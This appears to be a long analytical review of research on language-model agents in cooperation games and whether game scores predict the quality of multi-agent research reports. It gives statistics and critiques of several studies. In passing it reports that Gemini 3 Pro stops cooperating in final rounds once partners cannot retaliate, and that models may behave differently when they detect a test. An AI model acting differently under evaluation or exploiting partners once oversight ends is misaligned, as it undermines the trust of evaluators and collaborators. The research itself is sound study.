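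Cooperation also includes a willingness to punish free-riders, which contributions don't measure. In the earlier human experiment on which the sanctions game was based, players punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every language model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. The Ethiopian forest groups did well partly because their members were willing to confront rule-breakers. A model that contributes generously but never punishes free-riders might do well in a team of its own copies and badly in a team with one selfish member.

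### From one release to the next

A company that tests a model in games will probably replace it within a year, so the company needs to know whether the result applies to the next version. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), research on social dilemmas lacks comparisons of successive models from the same developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, makes such a comparison as part of a study of 25 models from seven developers in 38 games.

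Most of the games lasted ten rounds. The players saw the results of all previous rounds and knew which round would be the last. The models behaved much alike in tests of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's became more so. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among OpenAI's even smaller "Nano" models, it fell from 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. The two companies' ranking therefore reversed within two generations,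 and a buyer who chose OpenAI because of the earliest scores would have ended up with the less cooperative model.

In Affonso's figures, defection roughly doubles between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%. That is a large change for a product that the developer sells as an improvement. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would see 33 times as much defection, but the 33-fold change in the paper is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

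The fall also doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 39–40% for its small Haiku models. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation increases with size. But the small models played against both one another and simple programs with fixed strategies, while most of the large models, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's, played only against the programs. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in opponents.

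### The partner's part in the score

A model's cooperation rate can depend heavily on its partners, because many models respond to what their partner does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. Its overall rate of 71.5% therefore depends on how often its partners cooperated.

If a partner cooperates in a fixed share of rounds, whatever the model does, a model's expected cooperation rate is approximately

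*q* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × (rate after defection),

where *q* is the partner's share of cooperative moves. Applied to Affonso's figures for four models, the formula gives the following rates.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partner cooperates 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 84% | 49% | 13% |
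| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 75% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Claude cooperates far more than Llama when their partners are considerate. When partners nearly always defect, Llama cooperates more, because it is slightly more likely to cooperate after a defection than after cooperation. Both rankings are correct, and which one is more useful to a company depends on whether its agents will work with considerate colleagues or deal with hard bargainers.

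The calculation is rough, since a real partner reacts too. Two models that each return cooperation can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on the first few moves. The two rates also mix the model's response to its partner with its habit of repeating its own last move, because a partner who has just cooperated is often one the model has been cooperating with for some time. Han and colleagues separated the two effects in their own games and found that, in all five models, choices depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. The difference was small for Claude Haiku. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

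Average cooperation rates also don't show how behavior changes in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until round nine, but never cooperated in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as an end in itself and Gemini treats it as a means, but acknowledges that Claude may just not apply the reasoning that leads to defection in the last round. If Gemini's pattern carried over to a job with a deadline, an agent might share its budget fairly for most of the project and then stop once its colleagues could no longer respond.

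### Changing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the basic dilemmas the same but changed the surrounding rules. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A selfish player should defect when the game is played only once, and nearly all the models did.

Repeating the game with the same partner changes this. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. If the partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 points, 2 in each of five rounds. A player who defects from the start can expect 7, with 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four. Cooperating earns more points as long as the chance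 of another round is above one half.

With a reputation system, players had a new partner each round instead of a fixed one, but they could see what that partner had done in earlier rounds. In the fuller version, they also saw what the partner's previous partners had done. A mediator is a trusted third party that players can let decide for them. It might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegate to it, but defect for a player who delegates alone. The players proposed and voted on the mediator's plan.

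The players also wrote and voted on contracts, which attach payments to actions. For example, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that cooperator 2 points. The lone defector then ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1, so players no longer gain by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these changes, with the fuller version of the reputation system, makes the cooperative outcome possible even among entirely selfish players, but the results differed widely between the changes. The table gives average payoffs over all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common,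 as they might if users switched to whatever worked best.

| Rules | Equal mix of the six models | After successful models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their record and their partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
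| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The range from 0.07 to 0.80 comes entirely from the rules. The models' written reasons also suggest this, since in most cases the models cited their own payoff at least in part. A selfish model and a generous one will both cooperate under a good contract, so a game that includes one would do little to distinguish them. Shared tasks can have such rules too. If an administrator caps what each agent can spend, no agent can use up the others' budget, so a model's score in an unregulated commons game can predict little about its behavior there.

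A higher payoff also doesn't mean that a model is more cooperative. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, which the researchers attribute partly to it being too nice to partners that sometimes defected. The ranking also changed with the rules. Under the fuller reputation system, the same Gemini model had the lowest payoff and Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models elsewhere, had the highest. Each combination of models ran only three times, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than any single result.

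### Working with strangers

The difference between playing repeatedly with one partner and relying on the reputations of new partners matters most for agents that serve different owners and rarely meet the same partner twice. Cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed each round, even though the models could look up how each new partner had behaved. The models used these records poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and showing them more history made things worse. People seem to behave differently. In the most similar human experiment, they tended to give more in this kind of arrangement than in direct exchanges.

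An international contest in 2024 tested agents with unfamiliar partners in less abstract situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages and played games on a reality show. Sometimes a single agent joined a group of characters that the organisers had written, and sometimes copies of the agent formed the majority and interacted with a few outsiders.

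All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. Each team designed the program around it, which handled tasks such as memory, calculation and the instructions for each step. Differences between the agents therefore came from these programs. Workplace agents are also models inside programs with their own instructions, whereas a typical game tests a model with almost no program around it.

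The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores depended heavily on the scenario, with an average close to 0.9 in one but low averages in most. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The contest therefore measured ability as well as willingness, since an agent that was willing to strike but couldn't persuade its fellow workers to join would score badly.

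Several teams said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the 14 new ones that decided the contest. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The average of 0.43 is weak evidence about current agents, because the model was small, is now old and sometimes produced irrelevant text. But the drop from practice to contest suggests that scores in one set of scenarios may not reliably predict scores in another, even when both sets are variations on the same five themes.

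### One trait, several, or a response to the situation?

Some models appear in more than one of these studies, which makes a crude comparison possible.

| Model | In one study | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Paid 94% of its tokens into a public good (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Cooperated after 14% of its partners' cooperative moves and 22% of their defections (Affonso) |
| GPT-4o | Paid in 69% of its tokens and never gave 5 or fewer (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Free-rode in about 80% of public goods games (Tewolde and colleagues) |
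| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cooperated about 70% of the time over ten rounds (Affonso) | Defected almost every time in a single round (Tewolde and colleagues) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated about 39% of the time (Affonso) | Cooperated 37–45% of the time, depending on the units (Han and colleagues) |

Only Haiku's figures agree, and that could be luck, since the prompts differed in many ways. The other differences are easy to explain. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a single round, and an instruction to maximise points gives any player a reason not to. Conditions like these matter more because they don't raise or lower every model's score equally. In the public goods game with sanctions, Llama gave 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o mini gave 14.9, but in Affonso's games Llama cooperated far less often than GPT-4o mini, whose rate was 50.3%.

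If cooperativeness were a single trait, a model that scored high in one cooperation game would tend to score high in the rest. Affonso's study provides some evidence of this. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model and also the least trusting in games where a player sends money and hopes to get some back, while Claude Opus models were the most cooperative and the most trusting. Bargaining seems more separate, because models made similar demands whether or not they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But the separation isn't clear-cut, since the paper also reports that OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Anthropic's.

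Affonso also looked for patterns across all 38 games. The strongest accounted for about 25% of the variation between models and the next for about 10%, leaving roughly two-thirds that neither accounted for. This is only indirect evidence about cooperation, because the analysis included auctions and guessing games and used measures such as how consistent a model's choices were. A better test would use several wordings of each cooperation game and check whether models' scores in one game correlate with their scores in the others. Affonso has published data for individual games, but not with varied wordings.

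A model seems to have several tendencies rather than a single trait of cooperativeness. These include what it does in the first and last rounds, how it treats a partner who has defected and how it deals with strangers. GPT-5 Nano defected against nearly everyone, while Claude Opus 4.6 reliably returned both cooperation and defection. These ways of responding are stable, at least under one set of prompts, but each produces different amounts of cooperation in different circumstances.

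This is a reason to report a separate cooperativeness score for each game instead of a single average. Even these scores apply only to the prompts used to measure them, and a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The most useful scores will probably come from games that share the main features of the job the agents will do. If agents will work together for days under a common budget, a suitable test would be a repeated game with the same partners and a shared pool, worded in several ways. In a single round against a stranger, most recent models would probably look equally selfish.

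## Do game results predict how well teams of agents do scientific work?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether language models' scores in cooperation games predict how good their teams' reports are. They had 41 models play six games, and set teams of copies of each model to work on data-analysis projects with a shared budget. One game was a consistent predictor, as models that withdrew more from a common pool produced worse reports on all three of the study's measures. The other games were less reliable predictors. One of them switched from predicting more complete reports to predicting less complete ones when the researchers enlarged the study.

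All the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The first version of the study, from April 2026, had 35 models, and the October 2026 revision added four from the Gemma 4 family and two from Qwen3.6. Kumar and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, partly so they could afford to test a wider range and partly because they used two commercial models to mark the reports and didn't want either to mark its own work.

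### The six games

In the standard set-up, ten copies of a model play in two groups of five, usually for five rounds. Each player receives the rules and a summary of earlier rounds, and replies with a number. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model.

| Game | What a player chooses | Consequence | Best choice for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort, 0–10 | Payoff is twice the lowest effort in the game, minus the player's own effort | 10 |
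| Commons | Tokens to take, 0–10 | The remaining pool triples and everyone shares it | 0 |
| Commons with sanctions | The same, then whom to fine | A fine costs the payer 1 token and the target 2 | 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens to give, 0–10 a round | If the total falls short of 100, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings | About 1 a round |
| O-Ring | Units to withdraw, 0–10 | Everyone shares a reward, but only if both teams produce enough | 6 |
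| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens | Tokens kept stay as they are, tokens in the group pool double, and tokens in a global pool grow by half | All to the group pool |

In the commons game, which has the 100-token pool and the tripling rule, a player always gains by taking tokens. In the public goods game, a player likewise gains by keeping tokens, because each token put in the group pool becomes two, which five players share, so the giver gets back only 0.4 of a token.

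In weakest-link, by contrast, no player gains by slacking alone, so it isn't a social dilemma. If all ten players choose 10, each earns 10 points. If one of them drops to 0, that player earns nothing and the other nine get −10 each. The game tests whether players trust one another enough to make an effort, and the prompt makes that trust easier by telling them the best outcome is for everyone to choose 10.

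The collective-risk game lasts ten rounds, and each player receives 10 tokens a round. A player who gives one token a round gives up 10 tokens in total and protects the other 90. If nobody gives anything, each player has an even chance of keeping 100 tokens or losing them all, for an average of 50.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each unit a worker withdraws costs that worker 1 point and improves the quality of their part, but it also drains a pool of 200 units on which both teams depend. The workers' qualities multiply, so one useless part makes the whole product useless. If all ten workers withdraw *w* units, each team produces

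1,000 × (1 − *w*/20) × (*w*/10)⁵.

Both teams must produce at least 50 for anyone to receive the reward, which is worth 20 points to each worker. At *w* = 5, each team produces 23, so there is no reward and each worker loses 5 points. At *w* = 6, each team produces 54, and each worker finishes with 14 points. At *w* = 10, each team produces 500, ten times what it needs, and each worker finishes with 10 points. Withdrawing too little makes the project fail and withdrawing too much wastes the supply, so a high withdrawal score is not simply selfish or generous.

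The prompts in the first version sometimes give the wrong number of players. The public goods prompt, for example, lists eight group members instead of five. If the models received that number, they would have calculated their own return on a token in the group pool as 0.25 instead of 0.4. The study also lists the best contribution in the collective-risk game as 1.25 a round, which would be right for eight players but not for ten.

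In the first version's data, models did far better at weakest-link, where 64% came within 20% of the Pareto optimum (the best outcome for the group), than at the commons game, where fewer than 1% came near it. Some small models took 9.5 to 10 tokens in the commons game, chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in weakest-link and gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about one would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues say these models did not distinguish between the games. A model that always answers with a number close to 10 will look greedy in the commons game and public-spirited in weakest-link.

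Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B made more distinctions. They took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens from the commons and contributed 1.0 to 2.1 a round toward averting the collective risk.

### A research project with one budget

The simulated workplace is a small research organisation with four teams that work in sequence. The data team cleans and describes a dataset, the modelling team builds a statistical model, the evaluation team tests it, and the writing team, which can't run code, turns the other teams' documents into a scientific report. Each team has two agents, or three when a specialist is added, such as an error analyst on the evaluation team. A project therefore involves eight or twelve copies of the same model.

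Agents can run Python programs, read and write shared documents, and send messages to other teams. They can also ask another team to do more work or to start over, though their instructions describe starting over as expensive. After the members of a team finish their parts, they discuss progress twice, and the lead writes the document that goes to the next team.

The four tasks involve anomalies, biomarkers, ecology and geospatial data. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they know what a good report should contain. In the ecology task, the report should give the right number of species, identify an abrupt shift in the ecosystem and discuss how the species affect one another.

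All four teams draw on one pool of credits, worth between $0.50 and $10. Reading a million tokens of text costs $0.50 and writing a million costs $3. When 30% of the budget remains, the agents receive a warning to finish concisely, and at 15% they must finalise their work at once. Depending on the run, agents see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or no budget information.

The five budgets, three levels of visibility, two team sizes, four tasks and two styles of prompt make 240 possible conditions per model. Running all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled 3,473 conditions across the 41 models and did 17,388 runs. The sample is uneven, with 179 conditions for one Granite model and six for the largest Gemma 4 model.

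Most teams probably had more money than they needed. At the prices above and the token counts reported in the study, a run with the median input and output costs about $0.15. Only the two Qwen3.6 models spent more on average than the smallest budget, $0.50. The real charges may have been somewhat higher, because the instructions tell agents that each tool use also costs credits. But budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes, as one would expect if money seldom ran short. An agent that spends heavily takes little from its colleagues when there is plenty left, so many of these runs may not have posed much of a social dilemma.

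### Marking the reports

A commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored every report from 1 to 5 on three scales, and the analysis converts these scores to a range from 0 to 1.

Completeness measures whether a report has all seven required sections, from abstract to conclusion, with some substance in each. Quality covers method and presentation, such as whether the report gives specific numbers, uses statistical tests properly and builds on the other teams' work. Accuracy measures whether the findings match the known facts about the data. A report can therefore be complete and well presented but wrong. Accuracy was generally low, averaging 0.255.

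Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite marked reports from 1,239 of the same conditions. The two judges' marks correlated at 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. Gemini gave higher marks for accuracy, with an average of 0.395. Two human experts then marked 50 reports, and GPT-5.4 mini's marks differed from theirs by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

That is a large error for a single report, but random errors largely cancel out over thousands of reports, whereas systematic errors would not. If the judge's scoring favored the prose style of one family of models, that family's scores would stay too high however many reports the judge marked. The agreement between judges from two developers makes this less worrying for quality and completeness than for accuracy, the outcome a scientist would care about most.

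### From a game score to a prediction

A model's average in a game is a noisy estimate of how it usually plays, so Kumar and colleagues use a two-level statistical model. The first level estimates the disposition behind each game average. The second uses those dispositions to predict the report scores, while accounting for general ability, size and the conditions of the run.

In symbols, the first level for model *i* in game *g* is

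*ȳ*<sub>ig</sub> ~ Normal(*θ*<sub>ig</sub>, SE<sub>ig</sub>²).

Here *ȳ*<sub>ig</sub> is the observed average, *θ*<sub>ig</sub> is the underlying disposition and SE<sub>ig</sub> is the standard error, which is the spread of the results between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. The dispositions in a game also follow a normal distribution across models, so the method pulls noisy averages toward the middle of the group. The pull is slight because the standard errors in the first version ranged from 0.001 to 0.35, on a scale where the spread between models is 1. Even with the largest error, an average one unit above the mean becomes 1/(1 + 0.35²), or 0.89, based on the games alone.

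The second level predicts *y*<sub>ik</sub>, the report score of model *i* under condition *k*:

*y*<sub>ik</sub> ~ Normal(*α* + *β*·*θ*<sub>i</sub> + *γ*·*x*<sub>k</sub> + *δ*·*b*<sub>i</sub>, *τ*²).

*α* is a baseline, and *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's cooperative profile, its six dispositions kept as separate numbers. *x*<sub>k</sub> describes the condition, including the task, budget, visibility, team size and prompt style. *b*<sub>i</sub> describes the model's general ability through its scores on tests of instruction following (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and mathematics (MATH-500), along with its size and whether it is a reasoning model. *τ* is the unexplained spread. Each coefficient of interest, in *β*, is the expected change in the report score when a model's disposition in one game rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the equation stays the same.

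This equation has no term for lasting differences between models that the game and ability scores don't capture. Two models with identical scores would still differ in how well they write reports, and that difference would affect all of their reports. The analysis therefore treats 3,473 conditions as nearly independent, although they come from only 41 models and the game scores differ only between models. As a result, the published intervals are probably too narrow. With about 85 conditions per model, if these lasting differences made up just a tenth of the unexplained variance, a standard correction would make the intervals for the game scores about three times as wide.

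### What the games predicted

The table gives the coefficients from the revised study with their 95% credible intervals. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Higher score in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
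| Commons, tokens taken | −0.065 (−0.082 to −0.047) | +0.651 (0.597 to 0.705) | +0.043 (−0.041 to 0.130) |
| Commons with sanctions, tokens taken | +0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.520 (−0.578 to −0.464) | +0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | +0.013 (0.010 to 0.015) | −0.023 (−0.027 to −0.019) |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |
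| Public goods contribution | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | +0.151 (0.108 to 0.194) | −0.268 (−0.342 to −0.195) |

O-Ring withdrawal is the only score that predicts all three outcomes in the same direction. A model that withdraws one standard deviation more than average would be expected to score 0.23 lower on completeness, nearly a quarter of the scale. Its accuracy would be expected to be only 0.023 lower, which would hardly be noticeable in practice. All three intervals would still exclude zero if they were three times as wide.

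None of the three weakest-link results would, and they are mixed even at face value. Models that made more effort in the game produced slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were also less complete and of slightly lower quality.

The largest coefficients in the table come from the two commons games, and they make little sense separately. A coefficient of +0.651 implies that a model two standard deviations above the average in tokens taken would gain 1.3 on a quality scale that stops at 1. But the sanctions game is the same game with fines added, so a model that takes a lot in one presumably tends to take a lot in the other. For a model one standard deviation above the average in both, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving +0.131. The two scores predict quality mainly through their difference. Models did better if they took less once other players could fine them. In the first version,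 Kumar and colleagues interpreted this as sensitivity to punishment. With 41 models, a difference between two similar scores is hard to estimate, and a few unusual models can change it a lot.

Models that were better at following instructions produced better reports on all three measures, as expected, but a higher score on the knowledge test went with lower quality (−0.094) and completeness (−0.154). Knowing more is unlikely to make a model write worse reports. In the first version, Kumar and colleagues attributed a similar result to overlap between the knowledge test and other predictors, which can reverse the sign of a coefficient. The coefficients for the game scores could be reversed in the same way, since the equation includes six game scores and five measures of the models' general characteristics for only 41 models.

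All the predictors together account for 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. These figures include the effects of the tasks and the ability scores, so the games' own contribution is smaller.

### The first version and the revision

Kumar and colleagues fitted nearly the same equation in both versions of their paper, so comparing the two gives some idea of how stable the results are. The first version used 1,462 conditions and 34 of the 35 models, because one model couldn't reliably produce valid answers in the sanctions game. The revision used more than twice as many conditions, included the six additional models, and added the mathematics test as another control.

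| Game score | Quality, first version | Quality, revision | Completeness, first version | Completeness, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | +0.091 | −0.039 | +0.150 | −0.096 |
| Commons | +0.827 | +0.651 | +0.748 | +0.043 |
| Commons with sanctions | −0.632 | −0.520 | −0.578 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk | +0.012 | +0.013 | −0.004 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring | −0.146 | −0.162 | −0.216 | −0.232 |
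| Public goods | +0.321 | +0.151 | +0.001 | −0.268 |

The O-Ring results barely changed in the revision. The coefficient for weakest-link effort, the other main finding of the first version, changed sign for quality and completeness. It stayed positive only for accuracy, where it fell from 0.048 to 0.019. The coefficient for the sanctions game also changed sign for completeness. In each of these reversals, the intervals from the two versions are far apart. For example, the interval for weakest-link effort and completeness ran from 0.079 to 0.218 in the first version and is entirely below zero in the revision.

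More data should narrow an interval without moving it to the other side of zero. Either the new models and the new control changed what the coefficients measure, or the intervals were too narrow from the start. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case a buyer shouldn't use weakest-link scores to choose a model for this kind of work.

### Two checks on the method

The main analysis estimates the two levels together, so the report scores can influence the estimates of the dispositions that are supposed to predict them. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two stages. They first estimated the dispositions from the games alone, then drew 25 sets of values from those estimates and used them to predict the report scores.

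All 18 coefficients kept their signs. The O-Ring results again held up best, at −0.022 for accuracy, −0.129 for quality and −0.214 for completeness. The weakest-link result for completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval now included zero. Kumar and colleagues say the effects also kept their size, apart from this and two other exceptions, but that overstates how well the results for the two commons games held up. Their coefficients for quality shrank from +0.651 to +0.418 and from −0.520 to −0.261, and the share of the variation in quality that the analysis explained fell from 53% to 41%. Some of the apparent success in predicting quality came from letting the reports influence the game scores.

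The researchers also checked whether the wording of the prompts affected the results. They compared 18,000 games that used the standard wording with 5,925 that used a more conversational version. In the first version's figures, the wording changed the average distance from the Pareto optimum by 0.003 (interval −0.004 to 0.010), so they used only the standard wording in the rest of the study.

This shows that the new wording didn't make models in general more or less cooperative. Their ranking may still have changed, because models can respond to the same change in opposite directions, as they did when researchers rescaled the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. A correlation between models' scores under the two wordings would better show whether the ranking held.

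### An instruction that changed the games more than the work

Most of the study compares different models, but in one part the researchers gave the same models an added theory-of-mind prompt, which asks an agent to consider what the others know and intend. This moved play in the games closer to the Pareto optimum. The shift in the first version was 0.038, or about a sixth of the unexplained spread.

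In the workplace, the same kind of prompt raised completeness, which measures whether the report had all its sections, by 0.023 (interval 0.009 to 0.038). It had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. The first version found no effect on any of the three. An operator who used the games to choose between prompts would have picked the better one, but would have gained about two points out of a hundred on completeness.

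Kumar and colleagues also looked at whether the prompt changed how the teams worked together. They compared 1,159 runs that matched in everything except the prompt, and found no significant change in how often teams passed documents to each other, the most common form of contact between them. Direct messages and requests for more work were relatively rare.

In a separate analysis of team discussions, the researchers counted how often agents used 109 terms that suggest cooperation and 98 that suggest self-interest, leaving out any that appeared in the prompts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant link between how often models used these terms and how close they played to the Pareto optimum in the games. Self-interested terms were very rare, at 0.22 per thousand words compared with 22 for cooperative ones. This was the study's most direct test of whether models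 that cooperated in the games also sounded cooperative at work, but word counts are a crude measure because an agent can say "we" while spending the group's money.

### How much time the games save

The practical reason to use the games is that they take less time than a trial of the real job. Kumar and colleagues report that one sweep of the games takes 1.5 minutes and one run of the research task takes 10.4 minutes. But a single sweep is too noisy to use. When the researchers resampled their 50 runs of each game, the scores became stable after about 20 runs.

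Twenty sweeps take 30 minutes, about as long as three runs of the research task, so the games save less time than the paper's introduction claims. This comparison somewhat understates the games' advantage, because three runs of a job are also too few for a stable score, and a company with many different jobs could use the same game results for all of them. But a company with one job in mind could use the half hour to run three trials of that job and get direct evidence of how the model does it.

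A run of the research task used 164,005 tokens for the median model and over 668,000 for one of the Gemma 4 models, whereas a player in a game usually writes only a few dozen tokens at a time. Using games instead is likely to save more tokens for longer projects.

### Conclusions and follow-ups

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition is a distinct and measurable property of language models, which general ability doesn't fully explain. They recommend the games as a quick way to screen models before a company builds a costly team. Their abstract still states that models that coordinate well in games produce better reports on all three outcomes, but the revised weakest-link figures support this only for accuracy.

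They say clearly that they found an association and did not show causation. For example, an ability that the three tests don't measure might help a model both work out that it should withdraw six units in the O-Ring game and finish a report.

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison of games with team results yet, but some related work covers parts of it. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played coordination games once, without communicating. Pairs often did better than the Nash equilibrium, but most models did worse than it in team games with three possible actions, and larger models did no better than small ones. In the first version of the Michigan study, by contrast, larger models played closer to the Pareto optimum, and groups of ten coordinated well in the weakest-link game. Both results can be right, because the Michigan players had several rounds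 to adjust and a prompt that named the best choice.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five commercial models in the collective-risk game. Most gave about their fair share even when there was no risk to avert. If the open-weight models are similar, their contributions may reflect a habit of dividing things evenly rather than concern for the group. That might help explain why contributions in this game predicted so little about the reports.

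*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing cause and effect, because it used prompts to change agents' personalities and then observed their work. Making agents less agreeable harmed open-ended research collaboration and bargaining but had little effect on whether coding teams reached their milestones. The experiment did not use game scores, so it doesn't show that a game would have identified the disagreeable agents. It does suggest that whether games predict performance depends on the task, because a disposition that matters for writing a research report may matter much less for writing software to a fixed specification.

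## Are the more cooperative models the better teammates?

A game score can predict the quality of a team's report even if cooperation has nothing to do with it. If the small models that answered several of the Michigan games with a number near 10 also tend to leave sections out of reports, high numbers will predict incomplete reports, whether a high number was the generous choice or the greedy one. Testing whether cooperation helps requires checking whether the choice that is better for the group is consistently associated with better reports across games. In the revised study, it is associated with better reports less than half the time.

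### Counting the results for and against

The table shows how the reports changed as models made the more cooperative choice in each game. The tally is based on Kumar and colleagues' coefficients, though they don't tally their results this way. "Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. The table leaves out the O-Ring game, where the more cooperative choice can be to withdraw more or to withdraw less.

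| More cooperative choice | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: more effort | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Commons: fewer tokens taken | Better | Worse | Unclear |
| Commons with sanctions: fewer tokens taken | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Collective risk: larger contribution | Better | Better | Worse |
| Public goods: more for the group pool | Worse | Better | Worse |

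Six of the 15 results favour the more cooperative choice, eight go against it and one is unclear. Three of the five results for accuracy and three of the five for quality favour it, but none for completeness do. The results in the first version of the paper were more favourable, with seven in favour, three against and five unclear.

A tally counts a coefficient of 0.002 the same as one of 0.651, so adding up the coefficients is also useful. The revised equation predicts that a model one standard deviation more cooperative than average in all five games would score 0.014 higher on accuracy, 0.006 lower on quality and 0.741 lower on completeness. The first two differences are close to zero, but the third is nearly three-quarters of the whole scale, which is hard to believe. The likely reason is that the data included hardly any models that were more cooperative in every game. The small models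 that made the most effort in weakest-link, for instance, also took the most from the commons.

In their defense, Kumar and colleagues never combine the games into one score. They chose each game because it poses a different problem, and a set of scores can help predict performance even if some correlate with it positively and others negatively. A buyer who only wants to know which model will write the best report can use the scores without knowing why they work. But the mixed correlations don't support taking "cooperative profile" to mean that the agents will be considerate.

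### When withdrawing more is the helpful choice

The O-Ring game is the study's best predictor, since models that withdrew more units wrote worse reports on all three measures. Withdrawing units is how a worker contributes in this game, because the units go into their part of the product. The result is therefore not evidence that more cooperative models are better teammates, though the word "withdraw" can make it seem so by suggesting that a worker has stopped contributing.

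The first version of the paper uses both senses. It describes the game as a balance between building quality and leaving enough for others, but explains the completeness result by noting that one disengaged team can stop a project from finishing. A disengaged worker in the O-Ring game would withdraw nothing.

When all ten workers withdraw six units, each team only just clears the required output of 50. If one worker withdraws only five, their team's output falls to about 46 and everyone loses the reward. If one worker withdraws seven, they lose an extra point and gain nothing. So "all withdraw 6" is a Nash equilibrium as well as the best outcome for the group, and a player who cares only about their own score has no reason to withdraw a different amount.

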